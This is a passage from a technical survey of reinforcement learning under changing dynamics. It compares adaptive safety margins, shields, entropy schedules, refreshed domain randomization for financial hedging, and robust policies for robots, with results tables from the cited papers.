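These results support a changing safety margin but not a changing uncertainty set, because the method never computes a worst-case kernel. They also don't show what happens after a jump, because the parameters stay constant within each episode. The safety theorem assumes that $\Gamma_t$ covers the error with high probability at every step, whereas the adaptive rule guarantees only average coverage over many steps. With the 2 per cent target miss rate in these experiments, the basic rule would need 49 covered steps to reverse its adjustment after one miss.

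### Tightening the limit before a change

A margin that widens only after a miss is always late. Tomashevskiy (2026), in *Adjustment Speed as a Safety Constraint for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning*, tries to act before the miss by checking whether the agent can adapt as fast as the environment is about to change. A neural network summarises recent transitions as a point in an abstract space, and a second network forecasts where that point will be ten updates later. The distance between the current and forecast points measures how much the agent will need to adapt.

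The method compares this distance with the agent's capacity, which it estimates from training runs as a quantile of the shifts after which the agent soon became safe again. Let $x$ be the needed adaptation divided by the capacity. The highest risk that the agent may take is

$$\tau=\tau_0-\lambda\max(0,\,x-1),$$

so the limit stays at $\tau_0$ until the forecast change exceeds the agent's capacity. Above that point, a shield replaces actions whose predicted risk is over the tighter limit. A second version subtracts a penalty for risky actions from the reward during learning. This too is a change in a safety margin.

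Tomashevskiy tested the method on a simulated car merging onto a motorway, where traffic density, speed and aggressiveness switched at random. The table shows the share of steps with a safety violation, averaged over ten training runs.

| Method | First 1,000 steps after a switch | Steps 3,000 to 5,000 after a switch | Worst stretch of 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety mechanism | 6.9% | 7.0% | 8.4% |
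| Penalty only | 5.6% | 6.0% | 4.2% |
| Shield only | 5.1% | 3.1% | 3.4% |
| Both | 4.4% | 4.0% | 5.4% |

Both mechanisms together cut violations in the first 1,000 steps after a switch by about a third. But the traffic switched every two steps on average, so each of these windows contains about 500 more switches. This explains why the unprotected car does no better long after a switch than just after one. A switch was also equally likely at every step, so no method could predict when the next one would come. The results show that the method makes driving safer in constantly changing traffic, but not that it anticipates changes. Tomashevskiy reports no complete analysis of task performance, so how much the extra caution reduces performance is unknown.

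### A radius that follows the context

Guo's method for stock portfolios uses a network to set the radius of the uncertainty set, so the set can change without a prediction failing first. The average radius barely differed between the four market conditions discussed earlier. Guo also sorted the test days by radius. On large-radius days, the learned version earned 30.2 per cent a year and the fixed version 28.5. On small-radius days, the learned version earned 23.2 per cent and the fixed version 26.8. This is consistent with the network setting a larger radius when caution is needed, but the average learned radius was well below the fixed 35.4 in both groups, at 26.6 on large-radius days and 22.4 on small-radius days.

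The training method may help explain the narrow range. One term penalises any difference between today's radius and yesterday's, which discourages the sudden widening that a jump would require. Another term matches the radius to past forecast errors. When Guo removed that term, the radius collapsed to 1, coverage fell to zero and the portfolio lost 10.6 per cent a year.

Guo suggests correcting the normal version's low coverage afterwards with split conformal calibration. However, *Learning the Center and Radius of Wasserstein Ambiguity Sets* (2026) points out that the ordinary form of this calibration isn't justified for data in time order. For drifting data, the paper uses weighted and adaptive methods instead.

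### More exploration instead of more caution

A failed prediction can also be a reason to experiment. Wang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Tracking Drift*, adjust the entropy weight, which controls how random the agent's actions are. Too little randomness slows recovery after a change, while too much wastes reward in stable periods. If $\xi$ is the amount by which the best policy has just shifted and $\lambda$ the entropy weight, they bound the loss at each step by

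$$C_1\frac{\xi}{\lambda}+C_2\lambda .$$

The best weight is then $\sqrt{C_1\xi/C_2}$, so the weight on randomness should double when the shift is four times as large. The agent can't observe $\xi$, so Wang and colleagues estimate it from large temporal-difference errors, which are the gaps between the agent's value estimates and what it sees one step later.

They added this schedule to four standard algorithms and tested them on 12 tasks. After abrupt changes, the agents regained their earlier performance in 6 to 10 per cent of the total training time, compared with 12 to 16 per cent without the schedule. Some of the benefit has little to do with changes in the environment. On the simulated MuJoCo robots, the schedule raised the score of one algorithm, SAC, from 0.67 to 0.87 with abrupt changes, but also from 1.00 to 1.24 in a constant environment. SAC's score with abrupt changes was still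 30 per cent lower than in a constant environment, compared with 33 per cent lower without the schedule. Another algorithm, MEow, improved much more, with its loss falling from 27 per cent to 3 per cent.

The schedule changes only exploration. It has no uncertainty set or safety margin, and it makes the agent act more randomly when the dynamics are least certain. That may be acceptable in a simulator, but a robot near people would need a separate filter for dangerous actions.

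### When caution hides the recovery

Without the traffic cameras, the two-route driver learns nothing about the risky routes while taking the safe one. If the margin changes only after trips on a risky route, it never shrinks and the driver never goes back. If every correct prediction about the safe route shrinks the margin, the driver eventually returns because enough time has passed, whether or not the swap is over.

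Probing solves this because a few trial trips are quite informative. Three successes in a row have a probability of 0.86 on a good route and 0.17 on a bad one. But during the swap, the driver loses an average of one point on each trip on the bad route. DARLING probes with whole episodes of random actions, which would be hard to justify in a hospital or on a motorway.

In some systems, even a cautious agent can detect that the system has recovered. Gravity and friction affect every movement of Kwon and colleagues' robots, so even a slow drive far from any obstacle provides information. ADA-MCTS benefits in a similar way, but to a lesser degree, because its neural network applies what it learns in one place to similar places. If a change affects only places the agent avoids, the agent gets no such information and needs an outside sensor, a simulator or a limited number of deliberate trials.

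### An opponent that waits

An intelligent opponent can exploit a margin that shrinks in quiet periods. Suppose the opponent swaps the two risky routes only on steps when the driver takes one of them. With the original step size of 0.05, the margin starts at 0.145, just below 0.15. The driver takes the trusted route and loses 0.8 on average, and the margin rises to 0.19. The driver then plays safe for nine steps while the opponent does nothing, the margin returns to 0.145, and the cycle repeats.

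Over ten steps the driver earns a reward of 1, half of what it would earn by always taking the safe route. The rule misses exactly once in those ten steps, so it meets its coverage target even though the opponent benefits. *Conformal PID Control for Time Series Prediction* explains that this weakness is part of the design, because the update forces a miss after enough surplus coverage.

The natural defence is to set a minimum radius. Its usefulness depends on whether it is above or below the radius at which the agent changes its behaviour. A minimum just above 0.15 keeps the driver on the safe route permanently and guarantees 20 points in 100 steps, whatever the opponent does. But in ordinary traffic, the driver gives up most of the 64 points it would earn with a small radius.

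A minimum of 0.1 doesn't stop the waiting opponent, whose cycle never takes the margin that low. But it helps after a long quiet period, when the margin would otherwise fall to zero. The driver then changes routes after two misses instead of four, which saves two points after each swap and loses none while conditions are stable.

A minimum margin also preserves the important half of the coverage guarantee, the upper bound on the number of misses. The same sum still gives this bound, because the minimum can only make the margin larger than the basic rule would. The planner loses only the assurance that the set isn't too large.

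Existing methods set their minimums for other reasons. Guo's minimum of 0.0001 keeps the radius positive but is far too small to protect a portfolio whose typical radius is 24. Wang and colleagues keep the entropy weight above a minimum for numerical stability, which preserves some exploration but adds no protection. A planner who faces a real opponent, or a danger that can do permanent damage in a single step, has to base the minimum on the harm that one surprise could cause, because a long record of successful predictions is little evidence of how large that harm would be.

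## Training in simulators whose parameters keep changing

A planner with a good simulator can avoid choosing a radius or margin for deployment by giving the policy a memory, usually a recurrent neural network, and varying the simulator's hidden parameters during training. The policy learns to infer the current regime from recent observations and to act on that inference with more or less confidence. How cautious it becomes depends on how the parameters varied in training.

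### One draw per simulated path

Domain randomization usually draws the parameters once at the start of each simulated path and keeps them fixed. In *Robust Control under Stationary Ambiguity*, Mueller, Akkari and colleagues call this static randomization and explain why its benefit wears off. They use "ambiguity" to mean uncertainty about the hidden parameter, not an uncertainty set. At the start of a path, the policy must choose actions that work for many parameter values. Each observation then provides more information about the actual value. If different values produce different patterns of observations, the uncertainty shrinks to zero, and the policy learns to act with growing confidence. That confidence is justified in the simulator because the parameter never changes within a path.

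The example with two risky routes and traffic cameras shows what happens when the parameter changes. Suppose the driver trained in a simulator where one coin toss decided which route was good for the whole path. A step is informative only if one route succeeds and the other fails, and each informative step multiplies the odds in favour of the successful route by about 15.5. After 100 stable steps, the good route leads by about 40 informative steps. If the routes then swap, the driver needs about 100 more steps to cancel that lead, or about 1,000 if the swap comes after 1,000 stable steps.

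### Redrawing the parameter along the way

Mueller and colleagues propose that the simulator should occasionally redraw the parameter during the path:

$$X_t=\begin{cases}X_{t-1} & \text{with probability } 1-\alpha,\\ \text{a new draw from } \nu & \text{with probability } \alpha.\end{cases}$$

Here $X_t$ is the hidden parameter at step $t$, $\nu$ is the distribution it is drawn from, and $\alpha$ is the refresh probability. Static randomization is the case $\alpha=0$. Between two redraws, the path looks exactly like one from the original simulator.

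With $\alpha=0.01$, the driver can never be more than 99.5 per cent sure that the trusted route will be good on the next trip, because each trip has a 1 per cent chance of a redraw and half of all redraws pick the other route. Two clear signs are then normally enough to change the driver's mind, which takes about five steps on average, however long the stable period lasted.

The general principle is stationary ambiguity. Let $Y_t$ be the observation at step $t$. The filter

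$$\pi_t=\mathbb{P}(X_t\in\cdot\mid Y_t,Y_{t-1},\dots)$$

is the probability distribution of the hidden parameter given everything observed so far. Ambiguity is stationary if the joint distribution of $(\pi_t,\dots,\pi_{t+k})$ is the same for every $t$ and every $k$. Uncertainty may still be higher in a turbulent market than in a calm one, but it can't depend systematically on how long the path has been running.

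The condition holds if the parameter and the observations together form a stationary process with an infinite past. A simulator can satisfy the condition without being realistic. For example, a parameter that never changes satisfies it, because the value is already known from the infinite past and the uncertainty is always zero.

A policy's uncertainty is highest at the first step of a simulation, when it has no earlier observations. Mueller and colleagues therefore add a warm-up. They start the simulator $H$ steps early, with the parameter and first observation drawn from their long-run distribution. The policy receives observations during these steps but does not act until the task begins. A longer warm-up brings the uncertainty at the start of the task closer to its long-run level.

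The warm-up also prevents the opposite error, overconfidence at the start of the task. Simulators of share prices often start a hidden variable, such as volatility, at one known value. The policy then learns to rely on that value, which in reality it would also have to estimate.

### An investor whose market turns

Mueller and colleagues first test the idea on an investor who decides each day how much to put into one asset. The asset's average return, called its drift, is hidden. The best position is

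$$U_t=\frac{m_t}{\lambda(\sigma^2+r_t)},$$

where $m_t$ is the current estimate of the drift, $r_t$ the variance of that estimate's error, $\sigma^2$ the variance of daily returns and $\lambda$ the investor's aversion to risk. One investor assumes that the drift is fixed. The other assumes that it wanders gradually around its long-run average of 10 per cent a year. In the test, the true drift is about 36 per cent a year for five years and then −16 per cent for another five.

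The formulas and settings in the paper give these average estimates:

| | Assumes a fixed drift | Assumes a changing drift |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate just before the switch | 33% | 22% |
| Estimate five years after the switch | 10% | −2% |
| Time until the estimate turns negative | almost 12 years | about 8 months |

The first investor is still buying after five years of losses. The second earns less before the switch, because a lower estimate means a smaller position, but earns more over all ten years.

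The second investor's advantage comes from gradually forgetting old observations. It hardly depends on the term $r_t$, which is less than 1 per cent of $\sigma^2$ in both cases. An observation loses half its weight in about 47 trading days, and the estimate always stays closer to the long-run average than an estimate from recent data alone would.

A robust planner would do no better here. If it optimises for the worst fixed drift in an interval that includes both gains and losses, its best policy is never to invest. Mueller and colleagues also tried minimising the worst-case regret, which is the loss relative to an investor who knows the drift. The resulting policy is less cautious, but over a long horizon it has to settle on the best position for the drift it has observed. When the market reversed, it failed to adapt, as the policy trained with static randomization had.

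### Three hedging problems

In the main experiments, a bank has sold a contract whose payout depends on future share prices, and it hedges by trading the shares to offset what it may owe. Each problem lasts 64 trading days. The unknown parameter is the volatility of one share, the correlation between a share's price and its volatility, or the volatilities and correlation of two shares.

For each problem, Mueller and colleagues trained one recurrent policy with static randomization and one with refreshed randomization, drawing parameters from the same distribution for both. They set the refresh probability to $\alpha=0.01$, which leaves about half of the simulated 64-day paths without a redraw. The training objective was a weighted average of losses in which the worst outcome counted about 55 times as much as the best.

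In the regime-shift test, each policy observed 64 days under one parameter value, and the value then changed just as trading began. The table shows the losses under the training objective, as a percentage of the initial share price. "Best case" is the pair of regimes, before and after trading begins, that most favours the method named.

| Unknown parameter | Test | Static | Refreshed |
|---|---|---|---|
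| Volatility | Average with random redraws | 10.19 | 10.15 |
| Volatility | Best case for refreshed | 16.42 | 14.94 |
| Volatility | Best case for static | 5.42 | 5.93 |
| Price–volatility correlation | Average with random redraws | 19.99 | 19.93 |
| Price–volatility correlation | Best case for refreshed | 18.47 | 16.98 |
| Price–volatility correlation | Best case for static | 21.41 | 21.46 |
| Two volatilities and correlation | Average with random redraws | 2.66 | 2.61 |
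| Two volatilities and correlation | Best case for refreshed | 4.77 | 3.79 |
| Two volatilities and correlation | Best case for static | 0.81 | 1.16 |

Refreshed randomization lowers the loss by 8 to 21 per cent, with each figure taken from the pair of regimes where it helps most. When volatility is the unknown parameter, the largest gains come when volatility jumps from low to high, which is also where both policies lose most. But refreshed randomization raises the loss when volatility stays low throughout.

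The two methods have nearly the same average loss, even in the simulator with redraws, because many paths have no redraw and a new value is often close to the old one. Average loss alone therefore gives almost no reason to prefer either method.

To test what information the policies retained, Mueller and colleagues also trained small networks to estimate the current volatility from each policy's internal state. When volatility tripled, the estimate from the refreshed policy moved quickly towards the new value, and its uncertainty rose for a while. The estimate from the static policy moved more slowly, and its uncertainty stayed low even though it was less accurate. The refreshed policy had therefore learned something like a margin that widens after an unexpected change, although nobody had specified one.

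### Choosing the refresh probability

If $\alpha$ is very small, the policy behaves like one trained with static randomization. At many intermediate values of $\alpha$, it performs nearly as well as that policy when volatility is constant and much better after a shift.

If $\alpha$ is large, the policy does worse in both tests because the simulated paths no longer contain stretches of constant volatility that it could learn to exploit. At $\alpha=1$, the simulator draws a new value at every step, so past observations carry no information about the next one and memory is useless, as it is with a time-varying adversary. In the two-route example, the driver would take the safe route on every trip once $\alpha$ exceeded 0.75, because no amount of evidence could make a risky route look good enough.

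The planner therefore still has to choose a number that describes how often the environment changes. Mueller and colleagues offer no general rule for choosing $\alpha$ or the distribution $\nu$. The choice seems to require less precision than choosing a speed limit or a radius, at least for hedging, where a wide range of values worked.

### A test on ten years of share prices

For a test on real data, Mueller and colleagues used the shares in the S&P 100 index at the end of 2015. They fitted the distribution of volatility to prices from 2006 to 2015 and tested the policies on prices from 2016 to 2025. Each hedge lasted 128 trading days after a 32-day warm-up. They compared the two kinds of training with two standard hedging formulas, one using the average volatility of all past data and the other giving more weight to recent days.

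The test covered ten kinds of contract. On four common ones, including plain call and put options, all the methods performed similarly, with static randomization slightly ahead. On the other six, the refreshed policy always had the lowest risk, often by a wide margin. In the 10% of periods when volatility changed most, the refreshed policy was again the best overall, while the static one did worse than the simple formula with recent weighting on five of the ten contracts.

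This is better evidence about real regime changes than most robot experiments provide, because nobody designed the changes to suit the method. But the 128-day periods overlap and large American shares tend to move together, so the number of independent market shocks in the test is far smaller than the number of hedges. The static policy might also have done better with regular retraining on recent prices, which Mueller and colleagues considered too demanding to test.

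### When actions affect what the agent learns

The theory assumes that the agent's actions don't affect the process it observes. The bank sees share prices whether or not it trades, and the traffic cameras show both routes whichever one the driver takes. Without the cameras, the driver would have to explore, and stationary ambiguity doesn't specify when. Mueller and colleagues say stationary ambiguity is the wrong assumption for a robot in a new room, because the robot should explore and become less uncertain.

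The objective also differs from that of a robust MDP. It puts extra weight on bad outcomes but still averages over a distribution, so a disastrous regime has little effect if it is rare enough. Training does not guarantee a return for every kernel in a set, and it does not prepare the policy for parameter values outside the distribution. In the test on real prices, for instance, the policy had trained only on volatility of up to 100 per cent a year.

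### One policy for many uncertainty sets

Training can also keep an explicit uncertainty set and teach the policy to adapt to it. SIRSA, the method in *Robust Policy Learning over Multiple Uncertainty Sets* (Xie, Sodhani and colleagues, 2022), gives the policy the centre and width of the set as inputs, alongside the state. Training covers many sets, and the policy learns to act less cautiously when the set is narrow.

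At deployment, the agent starts with a given uncertainty set and narrows it from experience. Several neural networks each estimate the hidden parameters from recent transitions and the previous set. The average of their estimates becomes the set's new centre, and the spread becomes its new width. The policy can then maximise the average return over the worst fraction of environments in the set, for example the worst half.

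This helps when the agent can identify some parameters quickly but others only too late to act on them. In one task, a robot arm has to insert a peg into a nearby box with a small hole or a distant box with a large one. The agent can tell from a few movements how strongly the arm responds to commands, but it can learn the size of the peg only by trying a box, and it doesn't have time to try both. The table compares the average of the lowest returns across 20 new uncertainty sets.

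| Method | Lowest return |
|---|---|
| SIRSA | 83.4 |
| Identification without a focus on bad cases | 73.7 |
| Robust training over many sets, no identification | 70.6 |
| Robust training over one large set | 43.2 |

The last two rows differ mainly in whether the policy has information about which uncertainty set applies. Much of the loss from using a single large set therefore comes from preparing for environments the agent could have ruled out in advance.

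### A hidden parameter that changes every 50 steps

Xie and colleagues also tested SIRSA on the simulated Half-Cheetah robot. Every 50 steps of each 500-step episode, the simulator drew a new torso mass, joint friction and probability of joint failure from the initial uncertainty set. These changes were hidden from the agent. The returns below are averages over ten training runs, with standard errors.

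| Method | Return |
|---|---|
| SIRSA | 4,913 ± 65 |
| Average of five policies for parameters sampled from the initial set | 4,698 ± 31 |
| Policy that sees the true parameters | 4,580 ± 63 |
| Robust training over many sets, no identification | 4,336 ± 247 |
| Identification without a focus on bad cases | 4,277 ± 341 |

SIRSA came first, but the rest of the ranking makes it doubtful that it won because it tracked the changes. The second-best method does not account for the changes at all, and both methods beat the policy that is given the true parameters. Caution may not explain the result either, because in the main Half-Cheetah tests SIRSA did best when it averaged over the whole set instead of concentrating on the worst part. Every new parameter value also came from the initial set, so a sufficiently wide static set would have covered every change in the experiment.

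In a separate test, the agent's initial uncertainty set didn't contain the true parameters. Each true value was 25 to 100 per cent further from the set's centre than the set's edge was. All the methods did worse as the distance grew, but SIRSA and the method that only identifies parameters declined more slowly than the robust methods without identification, because their estimates can move outside the initial set. The parameters stayed fixed during the test, so it shows recovery from a wrong initial set but not from a sudden change in the parameters.

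### Robots that meet new conditions

Recent robot experiments support parts of this approach, but none repeats the comparison between static and refreshed randomization under controlled regime shifts. Singh, Morisawa and colleagues (2025) come closest in *Robust Humanoid Walking on Compliant and Uneven Terrain with Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They trained a life-sized humanoid in simulation, redrawing joint friction, damping and masses about every half second, or once in 20 control steps. They found this "much more effective" than drawing the values once per episode, but give no figures for the comparison. The real robot succeeded in six of nine indoor trials on soft and uneven surfaces.

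The policy has no memory of past observations, so continued uncertainty about an inferred regime can't explain the benefit. Singh and colleagues suggest that real joint friction is more complicated than the simulator's model, and that frequently redrawing the parameters stops the policy from relying on one simplified version. Redrawing may therefore help even when the real robot's dynamics never change.

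In a task from *GzDRL* (2026), a flying robot balances a pendulum while the simulator changes masses and motor response times by up to 10 per cent every ten episodes. The policy trained this way earned an average reward of 643 under varied dynamics, compared with 440 for a policy trained with fixed parameters. It earned slightly less during training, 398 compared with 428. Because the parameters stay fixed within each episode, these results are evidence for randomization in general but not for changing parameters during an episode.

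Queeney, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *GRAM*, combine inference from memory with a separate robust mode for a four-legged robot. A network looks at the last 16 steps and produces several estimates of a short list of numbers that describes the current conditions. If the estimates agree, the policy acts on their average $\hat\mu$. If they disagree, it moves towards a special input $z_{\text{rob}}$, for which it trained against an adversary that pushes the robot. The input to the policy is

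$$z=(1-w)\,z_{\text{rob}}+w\,\hat\mu,\qquad w=e^{-\beta\max(0,\,v-\delta)},$$

where $v$ measures the disagreement. Queeney and colleagues set $\delta$ at the 90th percentile of disagreement under familiar conditions and chose $\beta$ so that the policy is almost entirely in robust mode at the 99th. The scores below come from simulation, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Conditions | GRAM | Robust training | Inference only |
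|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.94 |
| Moderately unfamiliar | 0.79 | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Very unfamiliar | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.42 |

In 15 trials, a real robot carried a heavy payload, walked on a slippery surface or walked on a ramp that ended on foam. GRAM succeeded in all 15. The robust policy succeeded in 12 and failed in three because its wide, cautious gait got the robot stuck. The policy that relied only on inference succeeded in two, and many of its failures came when conditions changed during the trial, for example at the first step onto the foam.

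Mixing conditions within a path also helped GRAM, which alternates between its normal and robust modes during training, so one path can contain both. When Queeney and colleagues kept each path to a single mode, the score in very unfamiliar conditions fell from 0.58 to 0.46, while the score in familiar conditions stayed at 0.92. The robust mode still depends on the adversary used in training, and they warn that it may fail under more extreme conditions.

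In *Beyond Domain Randomization*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) propose retraining for changes that may fall outside any range of parameters anyone would choose in advance. Their method trains a policy and a model of the dynamics together in simulation, then adjusts the model with a limited batch of data from the real robot. They collect the data with several versions of the policy, because data from a single version would cover too narrow a range of movements. The policy then continues training inside the adjusted model, without further trials on the real robot. They tested the method on a two-legged robot with a payload of up to 80 per cent of its weight and on oiled ground, and report that it adapted competitively with conventional methods. Retraining suits a robot that will carry the same load for weeks, but not one that steps onto an unexpected patch of oil, because that robot has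 no time to collect data first.
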